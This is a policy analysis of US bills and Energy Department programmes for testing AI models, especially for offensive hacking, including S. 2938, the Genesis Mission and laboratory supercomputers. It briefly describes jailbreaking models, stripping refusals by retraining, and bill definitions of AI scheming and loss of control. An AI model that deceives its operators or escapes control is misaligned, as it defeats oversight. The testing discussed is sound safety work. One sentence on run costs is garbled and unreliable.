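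The working group could ask for a standard on a model's ability to hack, but the bill would not require one. The bill lists eight qualities for the group to consider. One is "security, including the propensity of the system for leaking data", which describes how well an AI system protects itself and the information it holds. A model could be secure in this sense and still be an excellent hacker. Hacking fits better under "capability", another quality on the list.

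Because agencies buy commercial models, a testbed restricted to agencies' systems could still test some of those models. An agency that used an AI agent to look for weaknesses in its own network would have good reason to want the agent's hacking ability measured, and other testers could then use the same method. But the restriction would leave out the models that most need testing: unreleased models, which no agency uses yet, and versions with their filters off, which agencies don't normally buy.

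### Offensive hacking in S. 3952

A broader Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952), addresses hacking ability directly. Todd Young of Indiana and Maria Cantwell of Washington introduced it on 26 February 2026. It would have the head of NIST and the Secretary of Energy jointly set up a testbed programme with the national laboratories within a year. They would have to give priority to finding "security vulnerabilities" of AI systems with respect to several dangers, the first being "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities". The wording is awkward, because an ability to attack others isn't a vulnerability, but the intention to test for that ability is fairly clear. The programme could use classified testbeds at the laboratories if necessary.

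The bill would also create a voluntary programme to test foundation models and the agents and robots built on them. NIST and the Energy Department would have to make their tests automatic and repeatable where feasible, and look for ways to run them with less computing power. They would also have to hold a hackathon in which people compete to find security flaws in AI systems.

Companies would not have to hand over anything. Even if a company were willing, another clause could cause trouble, because it allows only the company and NIST to access material the company marks as confidential. If the company marked its model's inner workings or an unfiltered version as confidential, the clause, read literally, would exclude the Energy Department's laboratories, even though their department jointly runs the programme and the tests might take place in their buildings. A separate agreement might get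 round this. The drafters may simply have copied the clause from the part of the bill on CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing unit, where the wording is almost the same.

| | S. 3162, 2023 | S. 3162, 2024 | S. 1633, 2025 | S. 3952, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | NIST | NIST and Energy jointly | NIST | NIST and Energy jointly |
| Subject | AI systems in general, including misuse | mainly federal agencies' AI systems | how to measure federal agencies' AI systems | AI systems in general, including companies' models |
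| Hacking ability | not named, but a form of misuse | possible under an ambiguous clause | possible under "capability" | named as a priority |
| Classified testbeds | as necessary | as necessary | not mentioned | if necessary |
| Time allowed to start | no deadline | one year | two years for testbeds | one year |
| End date | none | seven years after enactment | none | seven years after enactment |

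The idea of a laboratory programme predates 2026. The same bill's forerunner, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), has one section on AI testbeds and another on a testbed that NIST and the Energy Department would share to discover new materials. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation* lists the Energy Department among the partners in the testbed programme, with NIST, the National Science Foundation and private companies. More than 45 technology organisations, companies and AI safety advocates urged Congress to pass the 2024 bill, but it died with the other unfinished bills in January 2025.

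The sponsors have talked about the laboratories mostly as a source of discoveries. The Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) says that the testbeds will "accelerate groundbreaking AI innovation", and Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) also presents them as a way to speed up breakthroughs in fields such as quantum computing and robotics. Neither gives much indication that offensive hacking is at the top of the bill's list of dangers to assess.

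### The sponsors' reasons

Senator Ben Ray Luján's case for the TEST AI Act was that NIST and the Energy Department complement each other. According to his office's summary of the 2023 bill, *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act*, NIST knows about managing AI risks, and the Energy Department is the only agency with the computing and data "necessary to build and test advanced AI systems". This argument is much stronger for building AI systems than for testing their hacking ability, because those tests take little computing power.

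The sponsors also had local reasons to favour the laboratories. Luján's state has Los Alamos and Sandia, Marsha Blackburn's Tennessee has Oak Ridge, and Dick Durbin's Illinois has Argonne and Fermilab. Jim Risch of Idaho praised Idaho National Laboratory when the senators introduced the 2025 version. These four lead the Senate National Labs Caucus, whose purposes include raising the laboratories' profile (Office of Senator Jim Risch, *Risch, Luján Introduce Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems*, 2025). The other two sponsors of the 2023 bill, Thune and Peter Welch of Vermont, have no national laboratory in their states. Local interest helps explain why the bill gives the work to the laboratories without comparing them with other places that could do it, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

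By 2025 the sponsors' descriptions of the bill no longer matched its text. Risch said that it would use the laboratories to "establish safeguards to prevent misuse" of AI, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes Blackburn saying much the same, but S. 1633 has no provision on misuse. Their description fits the 2023 bill, which Durbin had recommended as a way to "safely explore the boundaries of AI", according to Vote Smart's *Durbin Joins Colleagues To Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Improve AI Testing* (2023).

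### Why the bill never got a vote

The bill seems to have failed because of indifference more than opposition. The Senate Commerce Committee voted for the new text on 31 July 2024, according to LegiScan's *TEST AI Act of 2023*, but Cantwell, who chaired the committee, did not report it to the full Senate until 17 December. That left 17 days before the Congress ended, and the Senate never voted on it.

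S. 1633 hasn't got even that far. LegiList's *TEST AI Act of 2025*, a record from June 2026, shows no action after the bill was introduced and referred to the same committee on the same day, and LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB1633* lists no companion bill in the House. Thune, who became Senate majority leader in January 2025 and has great influence over which bills get a vote, is not a sponsor of the new version. S. 3952 was also still in committee in late August 2026, according to Modern Action, and the last recorded action was to print a corrected copy. No later action on either bill is known as of December 2026, and both will die if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

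One reason for the lack of urgency may be that the two departments were already cooperating. They had signed an agreement on AI testing in 2024, and MeriTalk says S. 1633 would put this cooperation into law. The bill's supporters, including the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, could not point to a crisis that would follow if Congress did nothing.

Interest in Congress had also moved towards CAISI, which tests companies' models under voluntary agreements. In June 2026, the House Science Committee approved ten AI bills. Only one bill's summary mentions the Energy Department, and that bill is about measuring data centres' energy and water use. Another, which the committee approved 29 to 0, would give CAISI a basis in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that this bill would authorize $20 million a year for the centre, whereas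 Congress provided at most $10 million for fiscal 2026.

The laboratory programme did appear that month in a House draft, the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included a testbed programme very similar to that of S. 3952, with offensive hacking among the priorities, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Nextgov reports no objections to the testbed programme. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had supported the TEST AI Act, attacked the draft because it would override state AI laws for three years, and a commission of House Democrats said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Obernolte and Trahan later introduced one part of the draft as a bill, the part on independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced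 in House*.

### What NIST started without the law

NIST launched its own testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. In its launch notice, NIST (2026) calls it a "sequestered testbed environment", meaning that NIST keeps the test data secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers. Taking part is voluntary. An organisation can contribute a dataset with a task for models to perform, or submit a model to compare it with others.

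This is an evaluation platform for models, and so far it has nothing to do with hacking. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, in each of which the model receives text and an image and answers in text:

- 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons
- 10,000 trials on images of variations in the human genome
- 3,000 trials on recognising emergencies in public-safety images

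The programme is very new. It started with results from a single model and should eventually have hundreds of tests, according to NIST's road map (2026). The road map provides for sensitive government data but not classified data. NIST will publish the scores, although its *FAQs* warn against expecting a model to do equally well on new tasks.

AITE could still do part of the job S. 1633 would give NIST. A federal agency can submit its own data and find out which models handle it best, without a memorandum between departments or a working group. None of these NIST documents lists an Energy Department laboratory as a participant. A laboratory could join on the same terms as anyone else by supplying datasets or models, but the programme has no role for its cyber ranges or classified facilities.

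## The 2025 bill for compulsory testing at the Energy Department

On 29 September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced a bill that, unlike those described so far, would oblige companies to let the government test their models. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, would require developers of the largest AI systems to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over what it needed, including the models themselves. Releasing a system without doing so would cost a developer at least $1 million a day. The bill gives the department no power to reject a model that does badly, although some news reports described the programme as an approval scheme.

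### Who would have to take part

The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations). A one-exaflop computer would need a little over three years to do that many. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had used the same threshold to decide which models developers had to report to the Commerce Department, according to a 2024 letter from four senators that Senator Jack Reed's office published.

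A developer can easily add up its training operations, but the total is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* points out that better algorithms can make a model much more capable without a matching rise in computing. A smaller model that hacks well would fall outside the bill. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which is about as hard as passing a new law.

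Developers under the bill include anyone who owns or substantially modifies a covered system for commercial use, so a start-up that reworked a large open model would face the same minimum fine as the company that trained it. They also include companies that have only taken steps to start a training run, so the department could request material long before the model was finished.

The ban applies to "deploying" a system, which means giving anyone outside the company access to it, including by publishing it for download. A developer could therefore use a new model for its own research for months without breaking the ban, although it would still have to take part in the programme.

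### From request to report

Suppose a company has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to start selling access in two months. The Secretary could request the code, the training data, the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the software that runs it and a detailed account of its design. The material must be "necessary to carry out the program", so the company could argue that some of it is not. The bill sets no deadline for replying and no procedure for settling a dispute, and it does not specify who would decide that a company had failed to comply.

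The department would then test the model to estimate how likely it is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill's definition covers:

- loss of control over the system
- the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group uses it as a weapon
- threats to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure
- scheming, meaning that the system deceives its designers or operators
- significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets

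An attempt at any of these also counts. Testers could measure some of them fairly directly, but it's hard to imagine a laboratory experiment that would show one model's effect on the labour market. "Loss of control" includes any behaviour contrary to an operator's instructions. Taken literally, that would include a chatbot replying in French when told to use English, so the department would have to decide which failures to count.

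Red teams would also try to jailbreak the model, meaning to get it to do things its filters are supposed to block. The bill requires these teams to have expertise comparable to that of "sophisticated malicious actors". Where feasible, the department would also arrange classified assessments by independent outsiders and "blind" evaluations. The bill doesn't define "blind", but presumably the testers would not know whose model they were testing.

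Afterwards the company would receive a formal report on the risks and safety measures. The programme would also recommend ways to contain and reduce the risks, but the company would not have to follow this advice. The bill sets no deadline for the report, so the company in this example couldn't know whether it would arrive before the planned release.

The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme. The ban on deployment has no start date of its own, so for up to three months companies might have to take part in a programme that did not yet exist. A court would probably not enforce the duty before the programme began, but the drafters did not make this explicit.

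### No power to refuse a model

The bill has no safety criteria and does not let the department grant or withhold clearance. To release a model, a developer only has to take part in the testing and supply what the Secretary requests. Even if a model shut down a simulated power station in testing, the company could release it the day after reading the report. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* incorrectly reported that developers could not deploy a model until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", and that the fines were for operating without "government clearance". Biometric Update similarly wrote of "pre-market approvals".

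Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* followed the bill's text more closely, reporting that developers could not deploy their systems until they complied with the programme's requirements.

The department might still be able to delay releases. The bill doesn't define "participate", so a Secretary could argue that a company that releases its model before the tests are finished has not participated. Many companies would probably wait rather than risk the fines. Coyle (2025), in *S 2938 Introduced*, concluded that the bill doesn't allow the department to regulate developers but still creates "a de facto regulatory scheme". That phrase seems right about the pressure on companies, but once the tests are over, a bad result is not a ground for keeping a model off the market. In September 2026, senators were negotiating a separate draft that would give the federal government an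 explicit power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The fines may not deter the largest companies, though Biometric Update expects them to. The minimum fine for a full year is $365 million, while the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) puts the investment behind a leading model's weights in the billions. A company in a close race might pay the fine to gain a few weeks' head start, although the bill sets no upper limit on the amount.

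The bill could lead to a real approval scheme later. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing, certification and automated monitoring of AI hardware. If the department took all 90 days to set up the programme, it would have 270 days left to test models and write the plan. The department would update the plan every year until the programme ended, seven years after enactment, unless Congress renewed it. The programme would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, AI that could match or exceed people at most tasks and might escape their control. The options could include "potential nationalization", which Biometric Update called perhaps the most controversial clause in the bill.

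### Model access without a test range

S. 2938 would provide much greater access to models than any of the other bills. With the weights, the laboratories could run a model inside a classified facility and retrain it to stop refusing hacking requests. Unlike the British institute, they would not depend on a developer's willingness to switch off the filters.

The bill provides little else that a hands-on cyber test needs. It names no national laboratory or cyber range, sets no rules for isolating an agent during a test, and does not contain the word "cyber". The department could justify hacking tests as assessing threats to critical infrastructure, and probably would. But a Secretary could also satisfy much of the bill with jailbreak attempts on a chatbot, which test its filters rather than its hacking ability.

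The bill also authorizes no money. It mentions funding only to say that the Secretary may suggest more in the 360-day plan. To start within 90 days, the department would have to take staff and computers from other work. The bill requires expert red teams but, unlike S. 4664, does not provide for hiring staff.

Coyle also objects that nothing in the bill stops the department from sharing what companies submit, either on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act. The act's exemption for trade secrets would probably cover model weights. Still, S. 2938 has no clause to protect the information companies would be forced to submit, although S. 4664 and S. 3952 both have clauses to protect information that companies volunteer.

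### The Energy Department or Commerce

Senators had considered the Energy Department as an AI regulator before the 2025 bill. In April 2024, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, which dealt with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. They listed four options for overseeing frontier models: a new body to coordinate existing agencies, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and an entirely new agency. They cited the Energy Department's supercomputing expertise, national laboratories and long experience with classified and restricted data as points in its favour.

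They eventually chose the Commerce Department, and on 19 December 2024, with Maggie Hassan as a fifth sponsor, they introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Review Office there, according to the U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (2024). The office would have had 50 technical experts to review whether advanced models had adequate safeguards, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*. The bill expired when that Congress ended two weeks later.

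Hawley and Blumenthal's bill gives no reason for going back to the Energy Department. The best reason is probably the four senators' point about secrecy, at least for cyber tests. A detailed record of how an AI agent broke into a power company's control system would help an attacker, and the department already has staff with clearances and places to keep such a record.

The Energy Department might also be more independent of the AI industry than the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American business. Stevens had made a similar argument for FASST. But FASST would have made the Energy Department an AI developer, in partnership with parts of that industry, so its neutrality can be questioned too.

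Supporters of the bill generally cared more about making testing compulsory than about who would run it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed it as a move towards accountability for the most advanced developers, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. A year later, Hawley described the bill as a way to make existing government testing dependable. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that it needed "a little more process around it".

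The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, has made the fullest case against using the Energy Department, in response to a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that contains the same programme. The foundation wants the Commerce Department's CAISI to do the work because CAISI already has relationships with the developers and the laboratories. It calls the Energy Department programme an unfunded mandate. It also opposes compulsory access in principle and prefers voluntary cooperation.

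Its strongest objection is that model weights could be stolen. A leading model's weights fit on a thumb drive, and a government collection of several companies' weights would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The foundation counts 159 successful intrusions into the department's systems between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into Energy Department and NNSA business networks in the SolarWinds breach of 2020. In July 2025 foreign hackers breached the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes about 80% of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

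These are serious failures, but a breach of a business network doesn't prove that the department would lose weights kept on an isolated classified one. The bill calls for classified testing but doesn't require the weights to be stored on an isolated network, and a short clause could add that requirement. The department could also leave the weights on the developer's servers and test the model remotely, since the bill lets the Secretary choose what to request. That would lower the risk of theft but make it much harder to test the model inside a classified facility.

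Outsiders could not check the methods or results of a classified test, and a company that disagreed with its report might find it hard to get a second opinion. Representative Lori Trahan told a September 2026 event that a rival House bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, in public view, rather than leave it "buried inside the national security apparatus".

Critics also worry that S. 2938 would slow model releases. When the bill appeared, Axios reported that the White House had warned that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China. The length of any delay would depend mostly on staffing. A small team with no budget and several large models to test could hold up releases, and the laboratories already had trouble keeping staff.

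Even a well-staffed programme would miss some dangers. Biometric Update quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford University as arguing that testing before release is important but "not enough". He wants developers to report harmful incidents after release as well. S. 2938 defines an adverse AI incident in detail but does not require anyone to report one.

### The bill's progress in Congress

The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and in June 2026 Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* still listed the referral as the last action. Blackburn had become a cosponsor in March, the only cosponsor among the committee's 28 members. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), Blackburn, who chairs a subcommittee, might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but the AI industry's opposition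 might still stop it.

That same week, Senator Marsha Blackburn released the draft that the Foundation for American Innovation attacked. Her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the Energy Department programme alongside a legal basis for CAISI and new testbeds with the national laboratories. The draft would therefore set up testing in both the Energy and Commerce departments.

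Representatives Celeste Maloy of Utah and Sara Jacobs of California sponsored a narrower House bill, the ATOMIC Act, under which the Energy Department's laboratories would test large developers' models for nuclear dangers before release. According to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026), the bill includes a promise to protect trade secrets. An aide to Maloy described it as research and said that it was "not putting guardrails" on AI. The bill covers dangers such as interference with nuclear systems, but it would mostly not cover an AI agent's attack on an ordinary electric utility.

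In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938. Their letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), cited "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites and systems". The sponsors were now promoting the bill as an answer to AI hacking, although its text never mentions the subject.

They had little chance of success. President Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies could regulate themselves. Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that has the bill, was working on a different one with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Senator John Kennedy, who thought that passing any AI bill would be impossible before the November elections and probably afterwards too. *Bipartisan AI safety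 talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by the end of the month.

The committee does not appear to have acted on S. 2938 since, and the bill, like S. 1633 and S. 3952, will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley took a different approach and proposed a future bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

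## The Genesis Mission and the laboratories' supercomputers

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, FASST's successor, on 24 November 2025. Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the Secretary of Energy to combine the laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data and companies' technology into one AI platform for research. The goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The order doesn't require anyone to test a frontier model.

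### What the order kept and what it dropped

The Genesis Mission keeps all the main parts of FASST. Its platform must provide computing power, well-organised data, foundation models for particular sciences and tools for applying them, and the Secretary of Energy must find ways for companies to take part. Genesis adds AI agents that plan and carry out research, and a review of robotic laboratories where AI could direct the experiments. It is also larger than FASST, because the president's science adviser leads it across the government while the Secretary runs the Energy Department's part.

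The order gave the Secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify the available computers, and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of the challenges.

The word "safety" does not appear in the order. FASST had "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI as one of its pillars and AI governance among its intended outcomes, and Genesis has neither. This made little difference to cyber testing, since FASST had planned hardly any. But the order offers little justification for spending Genesis money on testing a commercial model. Its "Evaluation and Reporting" section requires a yearly report on the programme's progress, and the listed subjects do not include dangerous abilities in AI models.

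The order requires the Secretary to run the platform in line with the rules on classified information, supply chains and federal cybersecurity. Outside partners who use its data, models or computers must go through vetting and follow strict access rules. These measures would help a laboratory protect a company's model from theft, but they would not show what the model could do to an electric utility. The order also has no specific rules for containing the AI agents it would introduce in laboratories.

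The Department of Energy kept some of its testing work. In May 2026, its web page on AI opened with Genesis but still listed adversarial testing of models. That testing is not part of the mission the president set for Genesis.

### Money and projects

Like other presidential directives, the order provided no money. Congress, which never funded FASST, had already given the department $150 million in the July 2025 budget law to prepare scientific data and develop AI models for science. The department then offered $293 million for research on its list of challenges and received more applications than for any earlier funding call.

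The Department of Energy chose 278 projects for the Genesis Mission in July 2026, according to its announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to build and run nuclear plants faster and more cheaply. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026).

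In October, the Department of Energy added 12 larger awards, worth $159 million in total, and put the first year's count at 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). On the same day, it announced $96 million for early-career researchers (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026).

*White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies had together committed more than $5 billion to Genesis by July. Some of this may have come at the expense of other science, though Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, told Zhang in November that reports of his office diverting research funds to it were wrong.

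Securing AI is only a small part of the programme. None of the 26 titles in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* is about it. They cover nuclear waste, fusion, microchips, the power grid and the weapons stockpile, among other things. However, CDO Magazine's *DOE Launches 'Mjölnir' AI Testbed to Secure Energy Infrastructure* (2026), an article about a testbed at Livermore, includes "securing AI-driven tools" among the 26 challenges that the $293 million was for.

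The Department of Energy later drew up a list of 33 *Genesis Mission* challenges with other agencies, and one of them comes closer to model testing. Under "Software Understanding for National Security", AI agents would analyze programs whose makers can't or won't explain them and check whether they are safe to use. The challenge doesn't include testing the agents themselves. But attackers also need to be able to work out what an unfamiliar controller's software does. Anyone who builds an agent to do this will have to measure how good it is, which would also give some indication of its hacking ability.

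Some individual Genesis projects do deal with the security of AI. One protects the models that manage large batteries against corrupted training data, false sensor readings and hidden backdoors, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Ye is part of Genesis Mission to protect AI from cyber threats*. NIST has also joined Genesis. Its centres with MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, will evaluate how well AI agents defend power grids, water systems and hospitals, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI Enabled Research*. Testing a defender well requires a realistic network and a capable attacker. The same network could be used to test an AI attacker, although NIST's stated aim is only to test defence.

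The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* describes a three-part programme run by CESER, the department's cybersecurity office. One part is to harden the AI that operates or defends energy systems.

### The AI Bridge agreement

Genesis depends on companies and laboratories working together. Negotiating a separate contract for each project could take months, so the Department of Energy wrote a standard one, the AI Bridge agreement. The templates are in the department's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026).

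If, for example, a software company and Oak Ridge National Laboratory win an award together, the company signs a funding agreement with the department, and Oak Ridge gets its share directly from the government. A Bridge agreement between the two partners sets out the joint work and who owns the results, but no money passes between them. Either can leave with 30 days' notice. A July 2026 contract clause, Fermilab's *Clause H.46* (2026), requires a Bridge agreement for these projects and bars foreign companies unless the department grants a waiver.

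There are two versions. In the open version, the partners exchange nothing proprietary and intend to publish what they make, including any model weights. The other version includes a data use agreement that lets them keep new data and models confidential for up to five years. If they retrain an existing model, they choose in advance whether the new weights belong to the developer, to both partners or to the company alone. The laboratory may use a model the company already owned, but only for the project, and the company can revoke that permission.

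The data use agreement also contains Genesis's closest equivalent to a testing requirement. Before the partners release a model that could enable serious harm, such as pathogen design or "critical infrastructure exploitation", they must red-team it and assess its safety. They may have to restrict access to a dangerous model or withhold it from the public.

This clause is a better safeguard than anything in the executive order, but it has large gaps. The partners test their own work, and the template refers them to a NIST standard but does not call for a hands-on cyber test. A more serious gap is that the clause is missing from the open version, which is meant for models whose weights anyone will be able to download. The funding agreement has optional wording on resistance to attack and misuse that could partly make up for this omission if the department insists on it.

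A laboratory could in principle use a Bridge agreement to test a company's frontier model for hacking ability if the two won an award for that purpose, because the work can be whatever the department agrees to fund. The company would see benchmark results before publication, and it could withdraw its model if it disliked the project's direction. The agreement would save a laboratory and a willing company some legal work, but it gives the laboratory no power to make an unwilling company take part.

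### The machines

Three of the department's supercomputers exceed one exaflop. El Capitan, at Livermore, does classified nuclear weapons work for the three NNSA laboratories. Frontier and Aurora are for open science. The exaflop figures below are benchmark results as of November 2025. The entries for the two newest Argonne machines are based on the department's announcements that autumn.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main chips | Size | Classified work |
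|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore (NNSA) | AMD | 1.8 exaflops | yes |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | AMD | 1.35 exaflops | no |
| Aurora | Argonne | Intel | 1.0 exaflops | no |
| Venado | Los Alamos (NNSA) | Nvidia | 0.1 exaflops | yes |
| Equinox (planned for 2026) | Argonne | Nvidia | 10,000 AI chips | none announced |
| Solstice (planned) | Argonne | Nvidia | 100,000 AI chips | none announced |

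The department owns the four older machines. Equinox and Solstice are part of a partnership with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle. Lawrence Berkeley was due to get another Nvidia machine, Doudna, in late 2026, and Los Alamos is due to get one called Mission, for classified work, in 2027.

Unclassified systems can still restrict who uses them. According to the Department of Energy, Oak Ridge keeps veterans' medical and genetic records in a sealed-off part of its systems, from which approved researchers can use Frontier. A similar arrangement might work for testing a commercial model, but not if the test involves classified targets or results.

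### Training a model and running one

Advocates of the laboratories often cite these machines as a reason to test AI models there. Whether they are right depends on which part of testing needs the computing power. Two rough calculations help show this, though they are illustrative and don't describe any particular model.

The first is about training a model that takes 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. A computer that sustains 10¹⁸ operations a second would need 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.2 years. At 10¹⁹ operations a second, it would need 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. The biggest machines could reach the faster rate because AI training uses less precise numbers than the supercomputer benchmark does, and the chips process those much faster. But the laboratory would have to give up most of a flagship machine for months, and the scientists or weapons designers who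 use it would object.

At most, testers might retrain an existing model a little, for instance so that it stops refusing hacking requests. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Retraining a trillion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or ten minutes at 10¹⁸ operations a second. Real retraining would be less efficient and would take several attempts, but it would still need only a tiny fraction of the computing used in the original training.

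The second calculation estimates the memory needed to run a finished model. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up about one terabyte. Each of El Capitan's main chips has 128 gigabytes of memory, so eight would be just enough to hold the weights. Running the model also takes working memory to keep track of what an agent has done so far, which grows with the length of the run and the number of agents. Even if that tripled the total, the model would fit on 24 of these chips, and El Capitan has more than 40,000.

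A single test on a range is therefore a small computing job. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the laboratory needs only enough computers for the targets and the agent's tools.

Large sets of tests finish much sooner when many runs happen at once. Giving a model 20 attempts at each of 50 tasks, with three levels of hints, would take 3,000 runs. At five hours each, they would take 15,000 hours, or about 20 months, if run one after another, but just over six days if run 100 at a time. This requires computing power and a separate copy of the target network for each run. Testers can easily copy simulated office computers, but a room of real industrial controllers can usually host only one attack at a time. At $50 a run, the estimated cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest success on Zero Energy, using the model would cost $150,000. A government programme without a supercomputer could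 afford even ten times that.

Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research, which studies attacks on AI models, has made a good case for testing on this scale, though for a different kind of test. Its director, Edmon Begoli, told GovCIO Media & Research for *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* that such assessments take people "months and months", too long for an agency that wants to use a model within a month. The centre was building tools to check large numbers of models on high-performance computers. A program can try thousands of slightly altered inputs on a model without a target network, so this work suits a supercomputer much better than a range test does.

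Computing power limits a laboratory that wants to train its own frontier model, run thousands of tests at once or keep a company's weights inside a secure building, but it hardly limits a single range test. For keeping weights secure, a machine's location matters more than its size. El Capitan is useful for this because it is already on a classified network, and a much smaller computer on that network would also work. The laboratories also face competition for this work, since commercial cloud companies run classified data centres for other agencies.

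### Hosting a company's model

Even if a model fits in a supercomputer's memory, testing it requires time on a shared machine. Scientists usually apply for time months ahead, then submit their programs to a queue. Each program starts when enough chips are free and stops at a time limit, often after less than a day. This works well for a simulation that can save its progress and continue later. But an AI agent carrying out an attack needs the model to be available throughout, and a limit of a few hours could cut the attack off before it finished. A laboratory can reserve part of a machine for testing, but someone has to decide that testing matters more than the work it displaces. The Department of Energy's data use agreement does not exempt Genesis partners from the normal rules on computing time.

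The chips may be a bigger obstacle. Developers tune the software that runs their models for the chips they use, mostly from Nvidia, Google or Amazon. Frontier and El Capitan have AMD chips, and Aurora has Intel ones. Moving a model to these machines can mean rewriting the software that does its heaviest calculations. Small differences in arithmetic can also change a model's answers, and over hundreds of steps an agent might take a different route through a network. Testers would have to show that the moved model performs as well as the original before they could trust a low score. Venado, where OpenAI installed one of its models in 2025, avoids much of this trouble because it uses Nvidia chips.

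The developer's engineers would normally move the model, and they need clearances to work on a classified machine. They could do most of the work first on Tuolumne, Livermore's smaller, unclassified machine of the same design as El Capitan. But they would have to repeat part of it for every new model, and new models now come out every few months. A laboratory that only wants to run one company's model in isolation would probably do better to buy a rack or two of the chips the developer already uses and put them in a secure room.

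## Classified testing of AI models by the nuclear weapons laboratories

While the bills on AI testing were pending in Congress, the NNSA was already testing Anthropic's frontier model, Claude, in a top secret computing environment to find out whether it could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Two presidential directives and an agreement between the Energy and Commerce departments formalized this kind of testing but left most cyber testing to other agencies.

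### The 2023 mandate

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to plan AI testbeds and tools for evaluating models, and to carry out the plan as far as existing law and funds allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to show whether a model could produce nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats, and had to cover abilities that models were likely to gain soon.

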